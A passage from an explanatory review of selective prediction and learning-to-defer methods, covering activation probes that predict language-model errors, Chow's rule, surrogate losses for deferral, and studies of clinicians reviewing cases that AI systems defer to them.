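Without the probe, 10% of answers were wrong. Using it to withhold 14.4% of answers lowered the error rate among the rest to 6%. Withholding 29.9% lowered it to 5%, and withholding 52% lowered it to 3%. Out of 1,000 answers, the first 144 withheld would include about 49 of the 100 mistakes, so about one in three withheld answers would be wrong. Of the next 155, only about 16 would be wrong, or one in ten. The probe thus picks out a small group of suspicious answers quite well, but catching the remaining mistakes means withholding many correct answers.

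Huang and colleagues don't give error rates for the other scores at the same coverage, so the size of the practical advantage is unclear. Their method also needs a second pass through the language model. Reading layer 16 instead of layer 32 shortened this pass from 206 to 127 milliseconds, and the error rate was slightly lower at similar coverage.

### Predicting a mistake before the answer

A probe that reads only the question can route a hard question elsewhere before the model writes anything. In *HALT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose running such a probe while the model starts its answer and switching to a stronger model if the probe's score is low. They trained the probes on answers graded by GPT-4o.

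With Qwen2.5-7B on the trivia questions of TriviaQA, the question-only probe had an AUROC of 0.873, and a probe that also read the answer reached 0.940. Both scored higher than the paper's two baselines. HaloScope, which reads the hidden states of the answer, reached 0.855. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much they differ in meaning, reached 0.785 without any labels. With Llama 2 7B, the question-only probe barely beat semantic entropy on TriviaQA (0.821 vs. 0.812) and did worse on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro (0.712 vs. 0.768). The question-only probe is much faster, but it loses some accuracy because it doesn't use the answer. The results table does not compare it with plain output probability.

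*HALT* also reports a risk-coverage result for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, with accuracy rising from 85.7% without deferral to 95.6% at 60% coverage. But according to the paper's label counts, the model's accuracy on TriviaQA is 56.7%. At that accuracy, even a perfect ranking of its answers could reach only 94.5% at 60% coverage, so the curve must come from an easier sample or contain an error. The paper also has a placeholder, "xxx", where the gain in accuracy from routing should be. This leaves the AUROC as the only evidence for its routing scheme.

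### Confidence is not correctness

A model's activations can contain a detailed confidence signal that poorly predicts whether the answer is right. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) asked four models difficult factual questions with four options, then repeated the questions with a fifth option to abstain. A model's output confidence in the first round predicted which questions it would decline in the second. So did the confidence it stated in words when shown its own answer, and the two measures together predicted better than either alone.

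Researchers fitted linear probes to Gemma 3 27B's activation at the last token before the answer. The probes explained 58% of the variance in output confidence and 39% in stated confidence. Neither measure added much to what the activation already explained, so the activation held more information about confidence than either one.

To test whether this signal controls abstention, Kumaran and colleagues subtracted the average activation on low-confidence questions from the average on high-confidence ones. They then added this difference to the model's activations or subtracted it from them while the model ran. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when pushed hardest toward low confidence and on 7.0% when pushed hardest toward high confidence.

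However, the probe did no better than output confidence at predicting right answers, with an AUROC of 0.59 compared with 0.62. The steering results fit this. As coverage rose from 33.5% to 93%, accuracy on the answered questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, so the questions Gemma declined were not much harder for it than the ones it answered. Ashok and May likewise failed to predict wrong multiple-choice answers.

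*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) finds a similar gap in a newer model, Gemma 4 31B. The model's stated confidence was a better predictor of whether it would later commit to an answer or abstain than of whether the answer was right.

Letting a model decide when to abstain can therefore leave useful information in its output confidence unused. In the study by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, up from 63.7% when it had to answer every question. Its output confidence had an AUROC of 0.90 on separate calibration questions. If that AUROC held for the test questions, keeping the 43.4% of its original answers with the highest output confidence would have given an accuracy of at least 81%.

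### New datasets and question types

A probe trained on one set of questions may learn only what hard questions look like in that set. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Answer Needed* with linear probes given only the question, using models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on trivia also predicted success on other knowledge questions, and did so better than the models' stated confidence. About 2,560 graded questions were enough to train them for almost all datasets. But the probes and the baselines all transferred poorly to GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. This may be because a model can slip at any step of a calculation, which would be hard to predict from the question.

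Bhatnagar and colleagues also found that ranking transferred fairly well, with most AUROCs on unseen datasets between 0.75 and 0.93. But when Eusebi and colleagues left one dataset out of training and tested on it, their probe beat the top probability in only some combinations.

The hidden-state probes of Yao and colleagues lost most of their value on benchmarks they weren't trained on. Their average abstention accuracy fell from 75% to 61% for Qwen and from 73% to 61% for Gemma. With Qwen, the better of two fixed policies, answering everything or withholding everything, would score about 58%. Self-consistency, which samples five answers and checks how closely they agree, averaged 65% with Qwen and 70% with Gemma, even though its threshold also came from another benchmark.

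How well the probes transferred to other benchmarks depended heavily on the variety of their training data. Qwen probes trained on OCRBench, the most varied benchmark, averaged 67% on the other three, ahead of self-consistency at 63%. Those trained on charts, maps and web pages averaged 54%. A probe on Qwen's attention weights, which show how much the model draws on each part of the image, transferred slightly better than the hidden-state probe but was less accurate on data like its training data.

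Some transfer failures come from the threshold, not the ranking. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026) trained probes to detect questions that a given passage doesn't answer. This is a property of the question and passage, not a mistake by the model, but the transfer problem is the same. They compared a logistic regression classifier with a single direction, the difference between the average activations for answerable and unanswerable questions. The classifier caught slightly more of the unanswerable questions on familiar datasets, but on new ones its detection rate fell by an average of 30.2 percentage points, compared with 7.4 for the direction.

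In one of the worst cases, Lavi and colleagues took a direction from MuSiQue, whose questions combine several facts, and applied it to the simpler questions of SQuAD. With Llama-3-8B, the direction caught 18.5% of the unanswerable questions at its old threshold and 78.1% at a threshold reset for SQuAD, close to the 80.3% for a direction trained on SQuAD. A measure that also penalizes false alarms was nearly the same for the two directions, at 82.5 and 82.7, so the change of dataset had barely affected the ranking of questions. Lavi and colleagues didn't reset the classifier's threshold, which may explain some of its larger loss.

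## Should a case be deferred when the probe is unsure, or when the overseer would do better?

A correctness probe estimates how likely the model is to be right, but whether to defer also depends on how likely the overseer is to be right about the same case. If the overseer is equally accurate on every case, the probe's score ranks the cases in the best order for deferral. But when the overseer struggles with the same cases as the model, deferring whenever the probe is unsure can waste reviews and add errors.

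### Chow's rule

Chow's rule leaves the overseer out by giving every rejected case the same cost c. As before, q(x) is the probability that the model's answer to case x is right. Keeping the answer has an expected error of 1 − q(x), so the cheaper choice is to

reject x if 1 − q(x) > c

With a cost of 0.30, the hospital rejects every report that the model is less than 70% likely to get right. If the probe's score equals q(x), this rule is the same as the 0.70 threshold from the first section.

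An operator may find it hard to say how bad a deferral is compared with a wrong diagnosis. The operator can instead set a limit on selective risk and seek the highest coverage, or set a minimum coverage and seek the lowest selective risk. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that for any fixed classifier, both problems have a solution of the same form as Chow's rule. The system keeps the cases whose expected error is below a cut-off and, if necessary, chooses at random which cases exactly at the cut-off to keep.

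The cut-off for a single report's chance of error can be higher than the risk target. Suppose 400 reports each have a 0.5% chance of error and 600 each have a 3% chance. Keeping all of them gives 2 + 18 = 20 expected errors in 1,000 reports, or a selective risk of 2%. A hospital with a 2% target should keep the reports with a 3% chance of error, because the easier ones bring the average down to the target.

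Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) also shows that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rates at different cut-offs. Suppose raising the cut-off from 2% to 3% lets the system answer 100 more cases. Each has a 2% to 3% chance of error, so together they should add two or three errors. Adding up the expected errors from each such step gives the total without any labels. But this only works if the probabilities are exact, and a probe's scores are rarely exact probabilities.

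### Comparing the model with the expert

Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, describes abstention as the special case of deferral with one expert and a constant cost. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, replace the constant with the expert's own mistakes. For a model h and a deferral rule r, the error of the whole system is

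L(h, r) = P(case kept and model wrong) + P(case deferred and expert wrong)

The best rule picks the smaller expected error for each case. If the system keeps the case, the best it can do is predict the most probable label. Writing e(x) for the probability that the expert is right about a case with input x, the rule is to

defer x if e(x) ≥ the highest class probability at x

For an already-trained model, the right side becomes q(x), the chance that the model's answer is correct. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) adds a penalty c for calling the expert, so the system defers only if e(x) − q(x) > c.

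The expert may have information that the model doesn't. For example, the clinician could open the scan. The deferral rule is based only on the report, so it has to predict how much the scan would help.

In these two invented cases, the rules make opposite decisions:

| Report | Model right | Clinician right | Chow's rule, c = 0.30 | Comparison with the clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged description | 60% | 55% | defer | keep |
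| Unfamiliar format | 90% | 98% | keep | defer |

With 100 reports of each kind, both rules send 100 reports to the clinician. Under Chow's rule, the clinician makes 45 errors on the hedged reports and the model makes 10 on the others, for a total of 55. Under the comparison rule, the model makes 40 errors on the hedged reports and the clinician makes 2 on the others, for a total of 42, which is 13 fewer.

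### Training a deferral rule

Such a deferral rule is hard to train by directly minimizing the system's mistakes on labelled cases. A small change in the rule's weights usually changes no decision, so the number of mistakes gives the training algorithm no direction for adjusting them. Training also searches over the model and the rule together, and the best model depends on which cases the rule leaves to it.

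Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Who Should Predict?* that jointly finding a classifier and a deferral rule is computationally hard even when both are linear. Even if some such pair makes no mistakes, no efficient algorithm can always find a pair with an error rate even slightly below 50%, unless NP = RP, meaning that efficient randomized algorithms exist for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Without deferral, a linear classifier that makes no mistakes is easy to find if one exists.

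The proof uses an expert who always answers "no". Suppose the right answer is "yes" only for cases that meet two hidden linear conditions. A perfect system defers every case that fails the second condition, where the expert's "no" is right, and has the classifier check the first condition on the rest. Training this system would therefore mean learning two linear conditions at once, which is already known to be hard.

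The usual way around this is a surrogate loss, a smoother quantity that training can minimize instead. Mozannar and Sontag treat deferral as one more class. The network assigns probabilities to all the labels and to "defer", and these add up to one. The loss on a case with true label y is

−log p(y) − [expert right] · log p(defer)

where the bracket is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. When the expert was wrong, this is the ordinary loss for training a classifier. When the expert was right, it also rewards deferral.

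With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, minimizing this loss gives each label an output equal to its true probability divided by 1 + e(x), and gives "defer" an output of e(x) / (1 + e(x)). Because the denominators are equal, picking the highest output is the same as comparing e(x) with the probability of the most likely label. For the hedged reports, the outputs are 0.39 for the more likely label, 0.26 for the other and 0.35 for deferral, so the system keeps the case. For the unfamiliar format, they are 0.45, 0.05 and 0.49, so it defers.

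### What consistency promises

A surrogate loss is useful only if making it small also makes the system's error small. Researchers have proved three kinds of result about this. H is the family of rules that training can choose from, such as all linear rules.

| Result | When it applies | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-consistency | training can choose any rule at all | as the surrogate loss approaches its minimum, so does the system's error |
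| Realizable H-consistency | some rule in H makes no errors | minimizing the surrogate loss within H finds a rule that makes no errors |
| H-consistency bound | any rule in H, any distribution of cases | the system's error is close to the best in H if the surrogate loss is, up to a correction |

The last row includes a correction because a restricted family of rules can't always make the best choice on every case separately. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) explain that an H-consistency bound always implies Bayes-consistency. It doesn't imply realizable H-consistency, because in deferral the correction may not vanish even when a perfect rule exists.

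Mozannar and Sontag's loss is Bayes-consistent, but Mozannar and colleagues showed that it isn't realizable H-consistent. When the expert is right, it penalizes low probability on either the correct label or deferral, even though either choice would be right. Their alternative is −2 log(p(y) + [expert right] · p(defer)), which depends only on the total probability of the right choices. It is realizable H-consistent if scaling a rule's scores up or down gives another rule in H. They left open whether it is also Bayes-consistent, and *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) proved that it is.

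These results compare a rule with the best one available, which may itself be poor, so they don't put an upper limit on the error rate of a deployed rule. If the model and the clinician each have about a 60% chance of being right on every report, the best rule is wrong about 40% of the time, and minimizing a consistent loss leads to that rule. The results also concern the average loss over all future cases, while a hospital trains on a limited sample.

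Even an H-consistency bound can be loose. If it limits the system's excess error to √(2t), where t is how far the surrogate loss is above its minimum, then t = 0.02 still allows 20 percentage points of excess error (ignoring the correction). To bound the actual error rate, the hospital has to fix the rule and then count the whole system's mistakes, including the clinician's, on new labelled cases. Finding 30 mistakes in 1,000 reports would give a 95% upper bound of about 4%.

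A consistent loss can also be difficult to train with. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* that, under Mozannar and Sontag's loss, a case that five experts get right counts six times as much in training as one that they all get wrong, even if the five are copies of each other. Montreuil and colleagues instead use one output for the labels and a separate one for each expert's chance of being right. On a collection of clothing images, their version did better in all 36 matched comparisons.

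### Keeping the model frozen

Training the model and the deferral rule together lets the model specialize. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of cases, where the expert is perfect on the larger group. A linear classifier trained alone is optimized for both groups and may fit neither. If it is trained with a deferral rule, it can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one well.

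A hospital that uses an existing language model usually doesn't have this option. Retraining modern pretrained models can be too expensive (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026, *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*). Two-stage methods therefore keep the model frozen and train only the deferral rule. This suits a probe, which reads the model's activations without changing them.

Freezing the model also simplifies the problem. *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) shows that, with one expert and no price for a call, only the cases where exactly one of the two is right matter for training. When both are right or both are wrong, the decision makes no difference to the error. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 reports with the right answer, the model's answer and the clinician's answer:

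| | Clinician right | Clinician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 800 | 70 |
| Model wrong | 100 | 30 |

The model is 87% accurate and the clinician 90%. A perfect deferral rule would reach 97%, but only the 170 reports that exactly one of them gets right are useful for learning when to defer. The number that only the model gets right can also be very different from the number that only the clinician gets right, as it was in Li's experiment with reports of randomized trials.

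The hospital could train one probe to predict when the model is right and another to predict when the clinician is right, then compare their scores. Mozannar and Sontag criticize this approach because it doesn't let the model adapt to the expert, but a frozen model can't adapt under any approach. Alternatively, a single probe could directly predict the difference between the model's and the clinician's chances of being right. Mao, Mohri and Zhong developed losses for the two-stage setting that satisfy all three kinds of consistency when the choice is between the frozen model and one other expert. With a score for the difference, the hospital can also change how many reports it defers by moving a threshold, without retraining. Soen and colleagues did this with their own method at several deferral rates, and it still performed well.

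### When confidence is enough

A deferral rule that ignores the expert can still be optimal. Jitkrittum and colleagues proved that ranking cases by q(x), the model's chance of being right, gives the best possible trade-off between accuracy and deferrals if it produces the same order as ranking by q(x) − e(x), the model's advantage over the expert. The two orders always match when the expert is equally accurate on every case, because subtracting a constant doesn't change the order.

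The expert's accuracy doesn't have to be that uniform. Suppose the model's accuracy drops from 90% on clear reports to 60% on hedged ones, while the clinician's drops from 95% to 85%. Deferring a clear report improves expected accuracy by 5 points and deferring a hedged one improves it by 25, so the hospital should still defer the hedged reports first. If the clinician's accuracy on hedged reports were 62%, deferring them would gain only 2 points, and the hospital should defer the clear reports first.

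Deferring the cases where the first model is least confident can work badly when the expert is a specialist. Jitkrittum and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with a small general classifier and a larger one trained on all the dog images and a varying fraction of the others. When the larger classifier had seen all the other images too, also using its confidence to decide what to defer helped little. When it had seen only 4% or 2% of them, many of the images deferred because of the small classifier's low confidence were ones the larger classifier couldn't classify either. A rule that used both classifiers' confidence was much more accurate at the same deferral rate.

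Wrong labels cause a similar problem. In another experiment, the training images in 10 or 25 of the 100 CIFAR-100 categories had random labels. The first model was unsure about these categories, but the second was no better at them, so deferring wasted calls to the second model. In a third experiment, some categories had 500 training images and others only 50, while the test images were spread evenly across categories. The larger network did better on the rare categories, and a learned rule could send those images to it.

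The decision to defer has to be made without querying the second model, since the aim is to avoid querying it on every case. Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict the second model's advantage from the first model's output probabilities. This beat plain confidence in all three settings. But if the second model's errors are unpredictable, the best guess is its average accuracy, and the rule falls back to confidence. The small network can also overfit. In one test with a less specialized dog expert, a version trained on right-or-wrong labels did well on its training data but poorly on new images, although its hidden layers had only 64 and 16 units.

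### Calibrate-Then-Delegate

In *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026), a hazard probe reads the activations of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, and estimates whether a conversation is high-stakes. A second probe reads the same activations and predicts whether asking a more expensive expert would improve that estimate. If the second probe's score is above a threshold, the expert's estimate replaces the hazard probe's.

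The second probe predicts the delegation value. For a conversation x with true label y,

v(x, y) = probability the expert gives to y − probability the hazard probe gives to y

For example, one test case was a radiology report on a wrist, labelled low-stakes. The hazard probe gave a 5% probability of high stakes, so it put 95% on the right label. The expert was almost certain that the stakes were high. The delegation value was therefore about −0.95, and calling the expert would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. In another case, a user asked how to damage someone's car. The hazard probe confidently rated this low-stakes and the expert correctly rated it high-stakes, so the delegation value was about +1.

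Routing by uncertainty got both cases wrong. The baseline, McKenzie and colleagues' cascade, ranks a batch of 128 conversations by score and sends those closest to the middle to the expert. The wrist report was the 24th most uncertain and went to the expert, while the car question was 100th and didn't. The second probe routed both cases correctly.

Computing the delegation value requires the true label, so it isn't available for new conversations. Pona and colleagues computed it for 1,380 labelled conversations and trained the second probe to predict it from the activations. They also tried a simpler target, 1 if the expert corrects a mistake and 0 otherwise. With a weak expert and half of the conversations delegated, training on the delegation value gave accuracy 3.8 points higher than training on the simpler target. With 10% delegated, the simpler target gave accuracy 0.6 to 1 point higher.

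### Calibrating the threshold

The method can limit either the share of conversations that go to the expert or the error rate of the whole system. The researchers first use one set of labelled cases to discard any threshold for which another is at least as good on both measures and better on one. They then use Learn then Test to check the remaining thresholds in a fixed order on a separate set. Among the certified thresholds, they choose the one that does best on the measure without a guarantee.

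The system can therefore leave part of its budget unused. A rule that always sends a fixed share of cases to the expert has to keep sending them even when doing so does more harm than good.

Pona and colleagues tested two experts on four datasets: online conversations, clinical notes, doctor-patient dialogues and interactions with software tools. The strong expert, Gemma-3-27B, was much more accurate than the hazard probe. The weak expert was Llama-3.2-1B, the model whose activations the probe reads, and it was less accurate than the probe. The table shows the gains over uncertainty routing at a 35% budget, averaged over three training runs.

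| Expert | Gain in AUROC | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 4.0 points | 2.8 points |
| Weak | 4.4 points | 6.6 points |

With the strong expert, nearly all of the gain came from the second probe. Using its scores to pick a fixed share of each batch, without a calibrated threshold, improved AUROC by 3.8 points and accuracy by 2.8 points. With the weak expert, being able to call the expert less often than the budget allows also mattered. At a budget of 80%, uncertainty routing used the full budget, while Calibrate-Then-Delegate called the expert on about 35% of conversations and was more accurate.

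The datasets show where the calls went. The next table gives the average delegation value with the weak expert and a budget of 20%.

| Dataset | All cases | Cases chosen by the second probe | Cases chosen by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online conversations | −0.147 | +0.233 | +0.140 |
| Clinical notes | −0.182 | +0.057 | −0.230 |
| Doctor-patient dialogues | −0.290 | +0.112 | −0.048 |
| Software tools | −0.098 | +0.231 | +0.072 |

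The weak expert was worse than the hazard probe on average in every dataset, but the second probe identified cases in each where the expert helped. The result for clinical notes is the least certain, since the value of an expert call was negative in one of the three training runs. Averaged across datasets weighted by size, a call to the weak expert was worth about 0.20 with the second probe and 0.01 with uncertainty routing. For the strong expert, the figures were about 0.41 and 0.22.

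The second probe is still far from perfect. Its predictions had a rank correlation with the true delegation values of 0.57 for the weak expert and only 0.33 for the strong one. It also had an advantage over the hazard probe, which was trained on 8,000 synthetic conversations, because it learned from labelled examples of the four test datasets. Some of the gain may come from those labels, which could also have improved the hazard probe.

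### The accuracy guarantee

Pona and colleagues tested the error guarantee by setting a minimum accuracy of 80% with the strong expert and allowing a 10% chance of falling below it. They repeated the calibration on 500 random splits of the data. For comparison, they used a selector that accepted any threshold with an observed error of at most 20%, without a statistical test.

| | With the test | Without the test |
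|---|---|---|
| Splits with accuracy below 80% | 5.6% | 43.6% |
| Splits that returned a threshold | 66.0% | 99.2% |
| Share of cases sent to the expert | 45.2% | 20.8% |
| Average accuracy | 82.3% | 80.3% |

The last two rows cover only the splits that returned a threshold. Without the test, the selector tends to choose thresholds that barely meet the target on the calibration data, so many of them miss it on new data. The test requires a margin, allowing at most 98 errors (17.7%) when about 555 cases are used for testing. The extra accuracy comes from calling the expert more than twice as often.

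In the other 34% of splits, the method returned no threshold. An operator would then have to collect more labels, accept a lower target or send every case to the expert. Among the splits that returned a threshold, 8.5% missed the target, still under the 10% limit. All 500 splits reuse the same 1,586 conversations, so they can't show how the method would behave if the conversations changed.

The guarantee also covers accuracy on datasets with equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes conversations. It doesn't separately limit how many high-stakes conversations the system misses.

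### When the expert is a person

Both experts in these experiments were language models. A language model can give a probability for each of the 1,380 training conversations at little cost, and it gives the same probability each time if its settings don't change. A clinician gives one answer per report, usually without a probability.

A single answer is weak evidence of how reliable a clinician is on that kind of report. If a clinician would be right 80% of the time, one answer, scored as 0 or 1, estimates that rate with a standard deviation of 0.4. Averaging independent answers from five equally skilled clinicians would reduce this to 0.18, but would require five times as many answers. The hospital also needs the right answer for each report. Mozannar and colleagues suggest using the consensus of three or more radiologists as the label, with another radiologist as the expert. At four readings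 each, 1,380 reports would require 5,520 readings.

Some methods aim to work with fewer expert labels. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) generates artificial expert answers from a small number of real ones, and about 50 labels per expert were enough to close most of the gap to a system with full information. But the method assumes that an expert treats similar cases alike. Inconsistent mistakes break that assumption, and tired clinicians may make more of them than simulated experts do.

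Clinicians also disagree with each other, so the value of a deferral depends on who is on duty. *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* (Strong, Saha and colleagues, 2025) estimates each expert's accuracy on each type of case from a few past answers. If a clinician got t of n cases right, the estimate is (t + 1)/(n + 2). For 9 out of 10, this gives 83%, with a 95% range from 59% to 98%. On medical images, the method improved deferral by up to a relative 28% for experts absent from training. However, an average for each diagnosis can't show which reports the clinician would find hard, and the range is often too wide to tell whether the clinician would do better than the model.

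Experts also change over time. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) updates the deferral rule as new cases arrive. Its tests include human labels for small photographs, but the researchers grouped these labels into three artificial experts and added errors so that each was reliable on only four of the ten categories. These experts differ clearly, which gives the rule something distinct to learn, but a clinician's accuracy may shift gradually with workload or training.

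A probe can't detect such a shift from the report alone. Suppose the model is right about 60% of hedged reports and the clinicians used to be right about 75%. If experienced staff leave and the clinicians' figure drops to 55%, deferring these reports goes from preventing 15 errors per 100 to adding 5. The reports and the model's activations look the same, so the probe's scores don't change. The hospital would notice only if it kept checking some of the clinicians' answers against a reliable label, and it would then have to retrain and recalibrate the deferral rule.

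## What happens to the error rate once people decide the deferred cases?

Deferring a case replaces the model's answer with a person's, and the person can also be wrong. The error rate of the whole system is

total error = coverage · selective risk + (1 − coverage) · human error on deferred cases

Suppose the hospital's system keeps 80% of its reports with a selective risk of 2%, and clinicians are wrong about 5% of the reports they receive. Out of 100 reports, the system gets 1.6 wrong and the clinicians get 1 wrong, so the total error is 2.6%. But the 5% may be an average over all reports, and the deferred ones are usually harder. If clinicians are wrong about 15% of those, they make 3 mistakes instead of 1, and the total error is 4.6%.

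A guarantee on selective risk limits only the mistakes among the 80 reports that the system keeps. It holds however often the clinicians are wrong about the other 20. Reducing the selective risk can even increase the total error. If a stricter threshold lowers coverage to 60% and selective risk to 1%, the system makes only 0.6 mistakes per 100 reports. But the clinicians now read 40 reports, and if they are wrong about 15% of them, the total error rises to 6.6%. Of the 20 extra reports, the model was wrong about only one and the clinicians would be wrong about three, so a rule that compares the model with the clinician would have kept them.

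The hospital may also ask whether the system does better than clinicians who read everything. If clinicians decide the deferred reports equally well with or without the system, those reports make no difference, and the improvement is

coverage · (human error on kept cases − selective risk)

The system defers a fifth of the reports to clinicians. If they are wrong about 5% of all reports and 15% of the deferred ones, they are wrong about 2.5% of the rest. The system's selective risk on the rest is 2%, so using it prevents only 0.4 mistakes per 100 reports. The larger benefit is that the clinicians read a fifth as many reports.

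Some evaluations don't measure how well people decide the deferred cases. In *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives*, Ali, Li and colleagues (2026) classified orthopaedic notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi, but didn't test any clinicians. Accuracy was 71.5% on all notes and 84.4% on the 72.3% that the system kept. Mistakes on the kept notes therefore amount to 11.3% of all notes. That would be the total error rate if clinicians were always right about the deferred notes, and it would rise to 16.8% if they were wrong about a fifth of them.

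### A probe, a language model and twenty reviewers

Strong and colleagues tested people on deferred cases, using 100 reports on scans of the lower spine. For each report, a language model had to classify three kinds of narrowing as present or absent at each of six levels of the spine, which gives 1,800 yes-or-no questions. The right answer is "no" for about 95% of them. The researchers set aside 540 questions for testing.

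They compared three scores, each an estimate of the probability that the narrowing is present. The verbalised probability is the number the model writes in its answer, such as 60%. The hidden-state probability comes from a small neural network that takes as input the final layer's activations, averaged over the answer's tokens. The combined score is the mean of the two. Each score determines the prediction, and its distance from 0.5 determines the order in which cases go to a person.

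The table gives the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which plots accuracy on the remaining cases against the share deferred. This area is essentially one minus the AURC, so higher is better. The models are 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Tulu 2, an open language model.

| Model | Verbalised | Hidden state | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, base | 0.897 | 0.995 | 0.993 |
| 70B, base | 0.974 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
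| 13B, fine-tuned | 0.988 | 0.997 | 0.997 |

A system that always answered "no" and deferred at random would get about 0.95, because "no" is so often right. The base 13B model's verbalised probability did worse, but using its hidden states removed most of the remaining error.

The comparison doesn't isolate the value of activations, though, because the hidden-state network learned from about 360 labelled examples and the base model's verbalised probability used none. The researchers then fine-tuned the small model on the large model's answers, keeping only those that agreed with the labels. This narrowed the gap between the two scores from 0.097 to 0.010. Part of the original gap also came from better predictions rather than better ranking. The test set had about 27 positive cases, so small differences between scores near 0.997 mean little.

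In the pilot study, the researchers gave 20 people the 30 test cases with the least certain hidden-state scores, about 5% of the total. Each person read the report and answered. If the answer matched the model's, the person moved on to the next case. If not, the person saw the model's guidance, which included its main reasons for and against the diagnosis, and could then change the answer.

All 20 participants became more accurate with guidance, and on average they did better than the model alone. Whether they changed their answers depended on whether the model was right, so they didn't simply follow it.

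The procedure couldn't correct a mistake that a participant shared with the model, because that participant saw no guidance and moved on. Everyone who disagreed with the model received its reasons, so the pilot can't separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of learning that the model disagreed.

The participants were researchers with biomedical backgrounds. Spine specialists might make fewer mistakes and gain less from guidance. All 30 cases came from one dataset. The system also has no formal guarantee on its error rate, because its threshold was set to defer 30 cases, not to meet an error target. An earlier version of the work, *Towards Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Men and Noble, 2024), warns that differences in report style or format could affect performance.

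### Deferral to clinicians on recorded cases

Larger studies often rely on decisions that clinicians have already made. The best-known example is the study of CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), a system that learns when to rely on an AI tool's reading of a medical image and when to defer to a clinician (Google DeepMind, 2023). On a large set of UK mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the British practice of using two readers and an arbitrator, and it missed no more cancers. It also reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%.

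For tuberculosis, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of five commercial AI tools. With the other two, no deferral rule based on the tool's confidence score could have significantly improved the results.

Studies of related systems report that they save clinicians even more time. The system in *Enhancing diagnostic accuracy of medical AI systems via selective deferral to clinicians* reduced false positives in lung cancer screening by 11% at the same sensitivity, with 93% less work for clinicians. It kept its advantage with clinicians whose decisions were not in its training data. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports that a system for staging liver fibrosis needed a radiologist in 73.7% to 92.0% fewer cases. The radiologists were better at recognizing cirrhosis and the model was better at early fibrosis, so each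 could make up for some of the other's mistakes.

CoDoC's developers describe the settings as hypothetical. They combined the AI tool's scores with opinions that clinicians had recorded without knowing a system would later defer cases to them. The estimate of total error is right only if clinicians would make the same decisions after a deferral.

### How a deferral changes the reviewer

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians. The cases were 45 hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or several of these at once. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. In the AI cases, one group saw a prediction for every disease. For the other group, the system replaced the predictions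 most likely to do harm with the message "the model defers to you".

The researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide. The deferral rule was nearly ideal, since it hid every wrong prediction and only about 11% of the hidden predictions were right. The table shows how clinicians did on decisions where the prediction was wrong or the rule hid it.

| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
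|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A deferral message | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Seeing wrong predictions reduced clinicians' accuracy by 12 points, which is evidence that they relied too much on the AI. Hiding those predictions brought unneeded treatments back to the level without AI, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without it. Some may have taken a deferral as a sign that the disease was absent, although they had to confirm beforehand that a deferral did not mean this. The predictions still shown for other diseases may also have distracted them.

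The drop in accuracy from 62% to 55% wasn't statistically significant, but the increase in missed treatments was. If the hospital deferred 20% of its cases and they were as hard as these, the lower accuracy would add 1.4 percentage points to the total error rate. A simulation based on clinicians working without AI would leave out this added error.

Experience with decision support tools may help people avoid errors on deferred cases. Among clinicians who had used such a tool before, the rate of missed treatments was 2 percentage points higher after a deferral than without AI, compared with 13 points higher among the others. But the experienced group also contained more physicians and older clinicians, and the study was too small to test the difference.

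Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked what to tell a reviewer. The task was to say whether a photograph from an automatic camera in the Serengeti contained an animal. The model deferred about 1% of the photographs. It was correct on 97.8% of those it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred.

The researchers showed 198 people 80 deferred photographs each, chosen so that the model was right about exactly half. For each photograph, they told participants that the model had deferred, what it had predicted, both, or neither.

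People were most accurate, at 61.9%, when they were told that the model had deferred but not what it had predicted. They were 58.4% accurate when told nothing. Bondi and colleagues suggest that knowing about the deferral made people concentrate harder because they expected a difficult image. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy by 2.4 points on average. Showing only the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points where the model was right and lowered it by 8.7 points where it was wrong.

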